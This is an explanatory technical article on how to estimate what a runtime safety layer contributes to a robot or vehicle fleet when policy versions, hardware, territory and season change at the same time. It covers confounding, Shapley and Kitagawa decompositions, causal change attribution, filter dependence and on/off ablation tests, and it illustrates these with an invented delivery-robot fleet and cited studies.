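# Measuring what an added safety layer did when the rest of the robot fleet also changed

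## Why a fall in incidents does not show that the safety layer worked

A runtime safety layer is software or hardware that monitors a robot while it operates and blocks, changes or overrides actions it classifies as unsafe. Engineers have built such layers for road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms, mostly to constrain controllers that are too complicated to verify in advance. When an operator adds one to a fleet of delivery robots or self-driving cars, comparing incident records from before and after shows how many incidents the layer prevents only if nothing else about the fleet changed in between. Usually something else did change, such as when the robots got new driving software, moved to new streets or went from a busy season into a quiet one.

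### The parts of a safety layer

A robot's policy is the component that chooses its ordinary actions, and each release of that component is a policy version. In recent robots the policy is often a large neural network trained on human demonstrations. The safety layer ("the layer") sits between the policy and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function that takes the machine's state and the policy's chosen action, and returns the action that the machine takes. The returned action must keep the machine within stated safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, stay close to the policy's choice.

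*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the safety layer into a monitor, which scores the risk of the current state and proposed action, a fallback policy, which supplies a safe action, and an intervention mechanism, which determines when and how the fallback takes over. Many designs first try a smaller change to the proposed action. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches in a fixed number of small steps for a nearby action whose learned safety score is acceptable, and hands control to the fallback only if it finds none. On a delivery robot, this might mean that the policy proposes full speed across a driveway, the filter reduces the speed because a car is approaching, and the fallback stops the robot if no speed is safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists other variants, including layers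 that switch to a backup policy whenever they cannot certify that the robot could still recover from the proposed action.

A safety layer has to act while the robot can still recover, so it acts on a prediction. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

Sometimes it is clear what would have happened without the safety system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. We can credit the system with that rescue without using statistics. When a safety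 layer makes a delivery robot brake for a pedestrian, its effect is much less certain, because the pedestrian might have stepped aside or the robot's policy might have braked by itself half a second later.

### Why fleets change several things at once

A safety layer lets engineers change the control policy behind it without verifying the layer again, and Hobbs and colleagues list the wish to update complex software quickly among the reasons such layers are popular. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the safety argument should attach to the gate, so that the policy behind it can be retrained or replaced at will. An operator who installs a layer for this reason will release new policy versions more freely afterwards, so the incident record after installation reflects both the layer and the newer policies.

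Wan and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds under three conditions. The policy must have no route to the motors except through the gate, the gate must certify a whole set of actions at once, and the design-time proof behind the fallback must be sound, apart from small error probabilities that the theorem adds up. The probability of a safety violation then stays below a fixed ceiling whatever the policy proposes, even if someone swaps the policy mid-run. But two policy versions can have very different violation rates below the same ceiling, and the theorem does not determine how many violations either would have committed without the gate.

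Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a working fleet in which a separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectories generated by each car's learned driving model. Meanwhile, Waymo searches its driving records for poor behaviour, trains the model on better alternatives, tests the result in simulation and deploys the improved model. Waymo claims a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That figure is for the whole car, so the validation layer's share of the reduction could be large or close to nothing.

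Hardware and territory change too. Serve Robotics (2026), which runs sidewalk delivery robots in the United States, says it expanded from one city to 20 during 2025. According to its annual report for that year, *Form 10-K*, its third-generation robots have a higher speed, a drivetrain with suspension, better water resistance for a wider range of weather, and enhanced emergency braking. Comparing older and newer robots would therefore not isolate the effect of the braking, because the newer robots are also faster and probably run on wetter pavements.

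An environment shift is a change in where, when or among whom the fleet operates, and it can change results substantially by itself. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that today's manipulation policies remain highly sensitive to lighting, the pose of objects and even the wording of an instruction. Mahato and Ren (2026) isolated one such shift in simulation in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They froze OpenVLA, an openly available policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and ran it through 100 episodes with normal images and 100 with a black rectangle over part of the view. The starting positions, the physics and the definition of success stayed the same, but successes fell from 57 to 17. All the runs shared one random seed, so the 40-point drop is specific to that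 set-up. Still, an operator who had released a new policy in the same week would probably have blamed the policy for the drop.

The name for this trouble is confounding: the mixing of the layer's effect with that of something else that changed along with it.

### Two possible rates, one of them visible

A count of incidents means little without knowing how much the robots ran. Exposure is the amount of operation during which incidents were counted, in hours, miles or encounters, and the incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Public road data often lack exposure figures. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, first released crash reports on driver-assistance and self-driving systems, it noted that the companies held the figures for vehicles deployed and miles travelled but did not report them to the agency.

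Even when incidents are reported as a rate, the choice of denominator matters. Serve's fleet was available for a total of 455 hours a day on average in the last quarter of 2024 and 6,676 hours a year later, while the number of robots active each day rose from 57 to 547. Each active robot was therefore available for about 8 hours a day at first and about 12 a year later. If incidents per hour had stayed the same, incidents per robot would have risen by about half. These hours also count all the time a robot is ready for orders, so waiting at a kerb counts the same as crossing a street. The 9,809 daily hours that Serve Robotics (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026 also include its indoor robots, which work in hospitals. Dividing sidewalk incidents by that total would make the sidewalk robots look safer than they are.

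The effect of the layer is the difference between the incident rate with the layer and the rate without it, for the same policy version and environment. With *v* for the version and *e* for the environment:

$$\text{effect}(v,e) = \text{rate}_{\text{on}}(v,e) - \text{rate}_{\text{off}}(v,e)$$

A robot runs either with or without the layer in any given hour. If the whole fleet has the layer, the record contains the incident rate with the layer but not the rate that would have occurred without it. Statisticians call these two rates potential outcomes.

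In an invented example, a fleet of 400 delivery robots runs a total of 20,000 hours a week. In the busy season, with policy v1 and no safety layer, the fleet has 2.0 incidents per 1,000 hours, or 40 a week. The operator then releases policy v2 and switches on a safety layer as the quiet season begins, and the rate falls to 0.9, or 18 a week. The table gives the true rates behind these figures and leaves out the chance variation that real counts would have. The operator sees only the two cells in bold.

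| Incidents per 1,000 hours | v1 alone | v1 with layer | v2 alone | v2 with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy season | **2.00** | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Quiet season | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.00 | **0.90** |

The quiet season multiplies every rate by 5/6. Incidents fell by 55%, from 40 a week to 18, but the layer accounts for only two of the 22 fewer incidents a week, because v2 without it would have had 20 a week in the quiet season. If the operator had kept v1 through the busy season and added only the layer, incidents would have fallen from 40 a week to 28. The same layer therefore removes 30% of incidents under v1 and 10% under v2, and a fall of 55% is compatible with both.

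Incidents could have fallen this much even if the layer had no effect or caused incidents. If v2 alone would have had an incident rate of 0.9 in the quiet season, the layer had no effect. If that rate would have been 0.8, the layer was causing two incidents a week. The operator would have seen 40 incidents and then 18 in either case, so the two bold cells are not enough to tell which is true. Even with the whole table, the layer's share of the 22-incident fall depends on the rule used to divide it.

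The gap between 30% and 10% is an interaction, meaning that the layer's effect depends on the policy version or environment it works with. An engineer who measured the layer under v1 and applied the 30% to v2 would forecast 14 incidents a week in the quiet season, four too few. Whether the layer also interacts with the season depends partly on the units. Its percentage effect is the same in both seasons, but under v1 its effect in incidents per 1,000 hours shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5 because there are fewer incidents to prevent.

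A better policy can make a layer less useful, most simply because the two overlap. If v2 already slows down near driveways, the layer has fewer mistakes to catch there, and the remaining incidents may be ones it cannot stop, such as a cyclist hitting a parked robot from behind. Less obviously, a new version can weaken an unchanged gate just by retrying more often. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly passes an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the policy keeps proposing actions until one passes, and all its proposals are unsafe, the chance that one gets through is 40% within ten proposals and 92% within fifty, assuming the tests err independently.

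Some monitors depend on the policy still more directly. Agia and colleagues built one that measures how consistent the policy's successive action plans are. It takes its alarm threshold from successful runs of that same policy, so a new version may well need a new threshold. Training can also make the policy depend on the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the policy trains with the filter in place and learns to avoid needless overrides. Switching the filter off would then put the policy in conditions it never trained for, and its incident rate might be a poor guide to that of a policy trained without the filter. Laboratory studies can avoid part of this problem by freezing the policy, which few fleet operators can do for long. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) freezes a learned policy and examines how the filter's safety margin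 and choice of fallback affect the balance between safety and useful work.

### How a layer distorts its own measurement

So far the incident counts themselves have been above suspicion. A layer can alter them too.

A safety layer often brings new sensors and logs, which may record a scrape that would have gone unreported last season. Suppose that robots without the layer in the invented fleet record only 80% of their incidents, while robots with it record them all. Under v2 in the quiet season, the true figures are 20 incidents a week without the layer and 18 with it. The operator would see 16 and 18, so the layer would appear to cause two incidents a week when it prevents two.

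Recording gaps of this kind are common on the road, where companies can go weeks without learning of a fatal crash, so a robot operator can easily miss a minor injury such as a bumped shin. NHTSA warns that recording and telemetry vary widely among makers of driver-assistance systems, and that a maker may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month from federal investigators.

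Contacts can also fall because robots stop in bad places. A robot that freezes halfway across a street has touched nobody, so the contact log stays empty even if a wheelchair user has to steer around it into traffic. The layer enforces the limits its designers specified, and a minimum distance from people does not prevent a robot from blocking their way. Better engineering cannot remove every needless stop. Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can be both highly reliable and highly useful when the available observations cannot distinguish two situations that require different safe decisions. Such a gate will sometimes allow something dangerous or refuse something harmless. Operators could find some of the stops that the contact log misses in their support records. Serve's remote supervisors, for example, help robots at crossings and in conditions they cannot navigate.

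Incidents can also fall because the layer reduces exposure, the time robots spend moving. Suppose the layer keeps the invented fleet's robots standing for a tenth of their time, so that they move for 18,000 of 20,000 logged hours, whereas without the layer they would move for all 20,000. Eighteen incidents would then be 0.9 per 1,000 logged hours, 10% lower than with v2 alone. Per 1,000 hours of movement, the rate would be 1.0, the same as with v2 alone. The layer would have prevented incidents only by reducing travel, which the operator could also have done by parking some robots.

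Counting the layer's interventions does not measure its benefit either, even though they are plentiful and the log records every one. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal signals. In the runs with the black rectangle, it was very good at picking out the moments before a failure, scoring 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With normal images, the same monitor raised 3.32 warnings per episode. An episode can fail only once, so at most about three in ten of those warnings could have matched a failure of their own. They set the alarm threshold on the same runs in which they counted the warnings, so the number could differ on new runs.

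A low intervention count is just as hard to interpret. Interventions may become rare because the policy has learned to stay clear of the layer's limits, or because the monitor has stopped detecting danger. In the invented fleet, the layer would prevent two incidents under v2 in the quiet season whether it intervened 50 or 5,000 times a week.

The operator lacks the rate of 1.00 in the cell next to the 0.90, and the available kinds of evidence help with this in different ways. Theory can give an upper bound on the rate with the layer on, under stated conditions. Bench and simulation tests put one policy version through the same scenes with the layer on and off. In the working fleet, an operator can withhold the layer from a randomly chosen part of the robots (a holdout) or alternate it on the same robots in randomised periods (a switchback), and so observe both rates over the same period.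 A staggered rollout gives the layer to different sites at different planned times, so the sites still waiting serve as a comparison group. Counterfactual replay re-runs logged events in simulation with the layer added or removed; the logs may come from shadow mode, in which the layer computes its decisions but cannot act on them. Before-and-after comparisons and recall investigations deal with vehicles already on the road, usually without a planned comparison group, so they depend most on arguments from outside the data to estimate the missing rate.

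## Dividing an observed change among several causes

The invented fleet's incident rate fell by 1.10 per 1,000 hours, from 2.00 to 0.90. To divide that fall among the safety layer, the new policy and the quiet season, the operator needs the incident rates for combinations of the three that the fleet never ran, and a rule for sharing out the total.

### When the layer and the policy arrive together

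An effect is identifiable if the available data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) treats an effect as unidentifiable if two causal models imply the same available data but different values for the effect.

In the invented fleet, models that disagree about the layer's effect can fit the record equally well. Suppose the operator knows from earlier years that the quiet season multiplies the incident rate by 5/6. Policy v1 alone would then have had 1.67 incidents per 1,000 hours in the quiet season. The fleet had 0.90, so v2 and the layer together multiplied the rate by 0.54. In truth, v2 multiplied it by 0.60 and the layer by 0.90, but the record fits 0.54 and 1.00 (a useless layer) or 0.50 and 1.08 (a harmful one) equally well. Another year of records would make the estimate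 of 0.54 more precise but wouldn't show which pair is correct. A regression can't separate the two effects either, because its columns for the layer and v2 are identical, with 0 in every week before the release and 1 in every week after it.

*Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions* (2022) proves that, without restrictions on the causal model, data from joint interventions and ordinary operation do not determine the effect of each intervention alone. It also proves that such data do determine each effect in certain models with continuous variables and additive, normally distributed noise. Those models poorly describe a fleet of 400 robots with a few dozen incidents a week, because nearly every robot's weekly count is zero.

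Testing each change alone does not show their joint effect either, unless one assumes that the effects add. In the busy season, the layer alone lowers v1's rate of 2.00 incidents per 1,000 hours by 0.60, and switching to v2 alone lowers it by 0.80. Subtracting both reductions gives a forecast of 0.60 for v2 with the layer, but the true rate is 1.08. Multiplying the percentage reductions gives 0.84, which is still too low, because both changes prevent some of the same incidents.

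Researchers who studied COVID-19 restrictions had the same problem. *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave*, an analysis of German states, counts 13,700 possible sequences for seven measures, but governments mostly adopted similar sets within a short time. Restrictions on personal contact never came first in any German state, so the estimate of their effect is probably biased. *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence* explains that the effects of partly overlapping measures can be separated in principle, but the estimates have high variance.

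In a fleet, the order of the changes also determines which effect the operator can measure. If the operator switches on the layer first during the busy season and releases v2 later, the rate goes from 2.00 to 1.40 to 1.08, and the first drop is the layer's effect under v1. If v2 comes first, the rate goes from 2.00 to 1.20 to 1.08, and the second drop is the layer's effect under v2. The two changes must be far enough apart to measure each effect. With only one week of data on each side of that second drop, the operator would expect 24 incidents and then about 22, but each count typically varies by almost five due to chance.

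The worldwide COVID-19 analysis partly separates the effects of overlapping measures by using differences in how strict each measure was. An operator could do the same by running the layer with different safety margins at different sites, but would have to make an assumption about how the incident rate changes with the margin. For policies that tend to occur together, *Strengthening tobacco control research* mentions the option of evaluating the whole cluster. In the fleet, v2 and the layer together prevent 0.77 incidents per 1,000 hours in the quiet season. An operator can use this figure to decide whether to roll back the whole release, but not whether to remove only the layer.

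### How the order changes the credit

Suppose tests have filled in all eight cells of the fleet's table. One could start from 2.00, make the three changes one at a time, and assign to each change the fall that occurs when it is made. There are six orders in which to make the changes, and in each order the three falls add up to the full 1.10.

| Order of the changes | Layer | Policy | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
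| Layer, policy, season | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Layer, season, policy | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Policy, layer, season | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Policy, season, layer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Season, layer, policy | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Season, policy, layer | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.337** | **0.520** | **0.243** |

The layer's credit ranges from 0.10 to 0.60. The team that built the layer would presumably prefer to count it first, and the policy team would prefer to count it last. Each figure correctly describes the layer's effect in a different situation.

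The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, is the average over all orders. If *N* is the set of *n* causes and *f*(*T*) is the fall in the rate after only the changes in the set *T*, the share of cause *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(T\cup\{j\})-f(T)\bigr]$$

The layer's effects under v1 in the busy season and under v2 in the quiet season each get a weight of 1/3. Its effects in the two mixed situations get 1/6 each. The weighted sum is 0.60/3 + 0.12/6 + 0.50/6 + 0.10/3 = 0.337, which corresponds to 6.7 of the total drop of 22 incidents a week.

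The reason to use this average is that it is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions listed in *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021). The shares must add up to the total, causes that contribute equally to every combination must get equal shares, and a cause that never contributes must get nothing. The shares for the sum of two outcomes must also equal the sum of the shares for each.

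The condition about causes that never contribute guarantees a Shapley value of zero only to a cause that makes no difference under any combination of the other causes. Suppose the layer were useless under v2, so that v2 had 1.08 incidents per 1,000 hours in the busy season and 0.90 in the quiet one, with or without the layer. The layer would still have a Shapley value of 0.283, or nearly six incidents a week, because it would have helped under v1.

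### Changes in mix and changes within groups

The Shapley calculation above used all eight rates, but the operator has only two. Another method can separate at least the effect of the season from the rest if the logs show how the robots' hours were divided among different conditions. It splits a change into a part due to the mix of conditions and a part due to different rates within the same conditions. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 for comparing rates between populations, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version for wage differences in 1973.

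With *w* for the share of hours in condition *g*, *r* for the incident rate there, and primes for the later period:

$$\text{change}=\sum_g (w_g'-w_g)\,r_g+\sum_g w_g'\,(r_g'-r_g)$$

Suppose the invented fleet's logs record whether each hour was spent on crowded or uncrowded pavements. In the busy season, half the hours are crowded. Policy v1 has 3 incidents per 1,000 crowded hours and 1 per 1,000 uncrowded hours, which average to 2.00. In the quiet season, a third of the hours are crowded. With v2 and the layer, the two rates are 1.62 and 0.54, which average to 0.90. At the old rates, the change in mix would have lowered the average from 2.00 to 1.67, so it accounts for 0.33 of the total fall of 1.10. The lower rates on each type of pavement account for the remaining 0.77.

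The order matters here too. At the new rates, the same change in mix accounts for only 0.18, which leaves 0.92 within groups. Kitagawa's version averages the results from the two orders, giving 0.26 for mix and 0.84 within groups. This is the Shapley value with two causes, "mix" and "everything within groups". The season's share was 0.24 when the layer and the policy counted as separate causes, so the result also depends slightly on how the causes are grouped.

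This calculation assumes that the season changed only crowding. If robots also skid less in the quiet season because the ground is dry, the calculation counts that improvement in the within-group part. The 0.84 still reflects the combined effect of the layer and v2.

### Causal change attribution

Splitting the data by dozens of recorded conditions would leave most groups with no incidents, so newer methods replace the group averages with statistical models. Budhathoki and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For the fleet, the season might affect crowding, and crowding might affect incidents. A variable's mechanism is the way it depends on its direct causes. The method estimates every mechanism once from the earlier data and once from the later data. It then swaps the old mechanisms for the new ones in every order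 and averages the change in the outcome that each swap produces.

The analyst must know the causal graph, which must stay the same while the mechanisms change, and the mechanisms must be able to change independently of each other. Even an unchanged mechanism looks slightly different in two finite samples, so Budhathoki and colleagues suggest first testing whether each mechanism changed and giving it a share of zero if it did not. In their simulations, where the correct shares were known, shares from linear regression were close to the correct values when the true relationships were linear. Shares from boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of model, were less accurate, and their error grew with the size of the changes.

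Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the same idea to a drop in a prediction model's accuracy. They assume that the causal graph is known, that every variable in it is recorded, that its mechanisms change independently, and that the earlier data include every kind of case that occurs later. To estimate accuracy after only some of the changes, they give more weight to earlier cases that resemble the later ones. For their main test, they removed some older patients from US Midwestern hospital data to create a known difference, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths in intensive care, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the performance drop shrank by 36.6%.

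Zhang and colleagues also use a small example to show why the graph has to come from outside the data. The same loss of accuracy can arise when a change in one variable causes a change in another, or when the causation runs the other way. Each variable's correct share of the loss depends on that direction, which in general cannot be determined from the data.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a coarser answer that doesn't need the graph. They compare error rates only over conditions that are common in both periods, and count the rest of the difference as a change in mix. To find the common conditions, they train a classifier to predict which period a case came from, and give the most weight to cases where its predictions are least certain. On the invented fleet's figures, their formula attributes 0.84 of the fall to changes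 within groups and 0.26 to mix, the same as Kitagawa's average to two decimals.

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the data. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and their method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the recorded variables and employment. With education included, a new model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate in Maryland. Similarly, if the robots' logs omit something that changed, such as how many cyclists use the pavement, a change in the surroundings could look like a change in how well the robots cope with them.

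All these estimates can go wrong if the underlying model is poor. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, reduce that risk by combining a regression with weights. To estimate the rate that v1 alone would have had in the quiet season, their formula for the simplest case is

$$\mathrm{E}_{\text{after}}[g(X)]+\mathrm{E}_{\text{before}}\bigl[a(X)\,(Y-g(X))\bigr]$$

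Here *g*(*X*) is a model's prediction of the old incident rate in condition *X*, *Y* is the actual outcome, and *a*(*X*) is how many times as common the condition is after the change as before. Suppose the model ignores crowding and predicts 2.00 everywhere. The correct weights are 2/3 for crowded hours and 4/3 for uncrowded ones. Half the earlier hours are crowded and exceed the prediction by 1, and half are uncrowded and fall short by 1, so the correction is 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. The estimate is 1.67, which is correct even though the model is wrong. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero and the estimate is still correct. With several mechanisms, each needs only its model or its weights to be correct. The method also gives confidence intervals.

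In simulations, Quintas-Martinez and colleagues found that the combination did about as well as whichever part was correct, but its errors were clearly larger when both were wrong. The method needs only the causal order of the variables, not the full causal graph. However, the earlier data must cover the later conditions, and nothing unrecorded may change between the periods and affect both the recorded conditions and the outcome. An unrecorded change in rainfall would break this rule if rain thins out the crowds and makes the pavement slippery.

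Two applications to men's and women's pay show how much the data and the choice of outcome can matter. Budhathoki and colleagues used 1994 US census records and asked why more men than women earned over $50,000. They attributed almost the whole difference to men and women with the same education having different occupations. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assumed the same causal graph but used hourly wages from a 2015 survey, in which women earned $7.91 less. Education narrowed that gap, occupation widened it by slightly more, and most of it remained among people with the same education and occupation. The results don't contradict each other, since the year and the outcome differ. But an operator can't assume that each cause's share of a change in, for example, all contacts with pedestrians will be the same for injuries.

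These methods still give v2 and the layer a single share of the change in the fleet, because both alter the same mechanism, which turns a street scene into an incident or a safe passage. More detailed logs could divide that share by recording both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot took, which makes the policy and the layer separate steps. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) takes a similar approach, using maps of a machine-learning system to trace shifts to their source. Even with such logs, the operator would need to know what happens when a robot carries out v2's proposals uncorrected. Records from v1 can help only if v1 made similar moves in similar scenes, and they are probably scarcest where v2 behaves in new ways.

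Three papers from 2026 extend these methods but do not remove that obstacle. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* builds on the method of Budhathoki and colleagues. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tests data faults and population changes together, which would suit an operator whose cameras went out of adjustment just as the season changed. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* links the explanation of single incidents to the explanation of the average. If both use the same causes and replacement rules, averaging a cause's shares over the incidents gives exactly its share for the whole population.

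### Why a share does not settle whether to keep the layer

Suppose an operator running v2 in the quiet season is considering removing the layer. Removal would add 0.10 incidents per 1,000 hours, or two a week. Using the Shapley value of 0.337 would give nearly seven a week, because it averages in the layer's much larger effect under v1, which the operator has retired. If the late deliveries caused by the layer are worse than two incidents a week but not as bad as seven, relying on the Shapley value would wrongly lead the operator to keep the layer. Budhathoki and colleagues distinguish between finding which mechanisms were responsible for a change and predicting what an intervention would do.

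They reply that attribution helps people decide where to look. Something is always changing in a large system, nobody has time to investigate every change, and the shares can be used to find the few that matter most. The intensive-care test by Zhang and colleagues supports this, since the method picked out age and collecting data on older patients then helped. However, the size of the share attributed to age did not match the size of the benefit from collecting that data.

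The layer is also insurance against a bad release, so it seems right to average its value over more than the current policy. But the weights for that average should come from a forecast about releases, not from counting orders, as the Shapley weights do. Suppose the operator expects to run policies as error-prone as v1 for a tenth of quiet-season hours. The layer would then prevent 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14 incidents per 1,000 hours, or about three a week. The objection to Shapley averaging therefore holds for the decision about the layer, and the most useful row in the table of orders is one that adds the layer last.

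### Policies that come to rely on the layer

If v2 learned its behaviour with the layer running, "v2 without the layer" can mean either the same policy with the layer switched off or a separate v2 that learned without the layer.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, and some errors would damage a real robot, so engineers often put a safety filter between the policy and the robot during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with adding the filter only at deployment, which is simple but may leave the policy with unsafe behaviors. Training with the filter makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter.

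Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, describe two ways this happens. The filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the learning algorithm overrates bad proposals because good results follow them. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to get out of one. In simulations of robots crossing a shared space, they used soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, to train a policy behind a filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

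Such a policy would distort the measurement in the invented fleet. Suppose v2 had learned with the layer on and had 0.90 incidents per 1,000 hours with it, but 1.50 when the operator switched it off. Suppose also that a v2 trained and run without any layer would have had 1.00. Switching the layer off would add 12 incidents a week, which is a correct estimate of its effect on v2 as released. But if the company had never installed the layer, it would have had only two more incidents a week. The estimate of 12 is therefore the right one for deciding whether to switch the layer off tomorrow, but it is six times too high as a measure of what the company gained by adding it.

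It is unclear how often policies come to rely strongly on a safety filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies with several kinds of filter and tested them with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that policies trained with only a filter did markedly worse without it, while policies that also received a penalty for unsafe proposals could still reach their goals. This combination did not work well when Gadipudi and colleagues tried it with several robots at once in their own scenes. Robots that sensed only their surroundings collided in up to 44% of episodes.

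Their own method trains the policy only on the safe actions that the robots carried out, and also trains it to copy the filter in artificial near-collisions. Policies with local sensing then ran for 1,800 episodes without a filter and had no collisions. Policies that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the hardest setting.

Many engineers intend to leave the filter on, so they have no reason to prevent a policy from relying on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats this reliance as harmless when the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can train behind a suitable filter and run with the same one without losing any performance in the long run. Adapting to the filter can even help. In *FAITH* (2026), policies that did not train through the filter performed their tasks less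 well once it was correcting them. A layer added to an existing policy may therefore look worse at first than it will after the next round of training.

A policy can probably also come to rely on the layer even if no one chooses to train it behind a filter. If v3 learns from fleet logs recorded with the layer on, they will contain few of the near-collisions that the layer prevented, the same gap that Gadipudi and colleagues describe. To continue measuring what the layer adds, the operator would have to keep training a version of the policy on data from robots that run without it.

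## Bench and simulation tests with the layer on and off

An ablation test removes one component from a system and leaves the rest unchanged. To ablate a safety layer, engineers run the same policy version on the same tasks from the same starting states, with the layer on and with it off. This is the cleanest comparison available because the engineers control when the layer runs, so its effect can't be confused with that of a new season or software release.

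A simulator can even repeat a scene exactly, including the random numbers that the policy uses, and so produce both potential outcomes for that scene. If *Y* is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for a run without one, the layer's average effect over *n* scenes is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(\text{on})-Y_i(\text{off})\bigr]$$

The change in each scene matters as well as the average. Suppose 1,000 simulated street crossings produce 120 collisions with v2 alone and 108 with v2 and the layer. The layer may have prevented 12 collisions and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 28. In the second case the engineers should look for a fault, such as stopping in front of cyclists. They can tell the two cases apart by running the same scenes with the layer on and off, which isn't possible in a field trial that compares separate groups of robots.

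*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses this kind of matching, comparing filters on the same 50 scenes per task. On real robots, people have to reset the objects by hand, so the starting states match only roughly.

### Collisions prevented and tasks completed

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) tested a safety layer with a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) policy, the same kind as OpenVLA. The layer tracks one obstacle by camera and changes the policy's commands only as much as needed to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. In the physical test, a small arm did tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup while someone carried an obstacle across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the layer on and in 11 of 16 with it off.

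If the layer did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred such experiments, assuming independent episodes. But a person who knows the layer is on might carry the obstacle differently. The arm finished its task in 11 episodes with the layer and 13 without. With so few episodes, the true change in task success could be anything from a loss of about 40 percentage points to a gain of about 17.

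Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations were much larger, with 624 episodes in each of six conditions. Collisions fell from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, while task success hardly changed, from 62.9% to 61.4%. Episodes from the same scene resemble each other, so treating each one as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. The researchers instead averaged the differences within each scene and ran the statistical tests on those averages.

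Robots often complete a task but hit something on the way, so *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also reports a safe-success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations, this rate rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. In *VLPSA* (2026), a filter nearly doubled safe success on one set of tasks but lowered total success. Some tasks failed because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Whether the lost successes matter depends on what the robot was hitting, since a delivery that knocks someone over is not worth keeping, while one that brushes a hedge probably is.

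The definition of a collision also affects the result. Agarwal and Raghunathan's main measure counts any episode in which the obstacle moves more than a millimetre from where it should be, and by that measure the layer prevented 58% of collisions. If only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle are counted, the figure is 76%. *VLPSA* reports a similar problem in simulation, where the robot actually overlapped an object in 89% of the recorded collisions without the filter but only 41% of those with it, so the raw counts probably understate the filter's benefit.

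In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested their safety layer on a wheeled Stretch robot that had to reach a place named in a written instruction. The layer replaces commands that would break its obstacle rules, unless a mathematical analysis has already certified that the policy acts safely in that situation. With the layer on, the robot succeeded in 61.1% of 18 episodes and had no collisions. With the layer off, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. This is good evidence that the layer helped in that room, but weaker evidence that collisions are now rare, since a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would still complete 18 episodes without a collision about one time in twenty.

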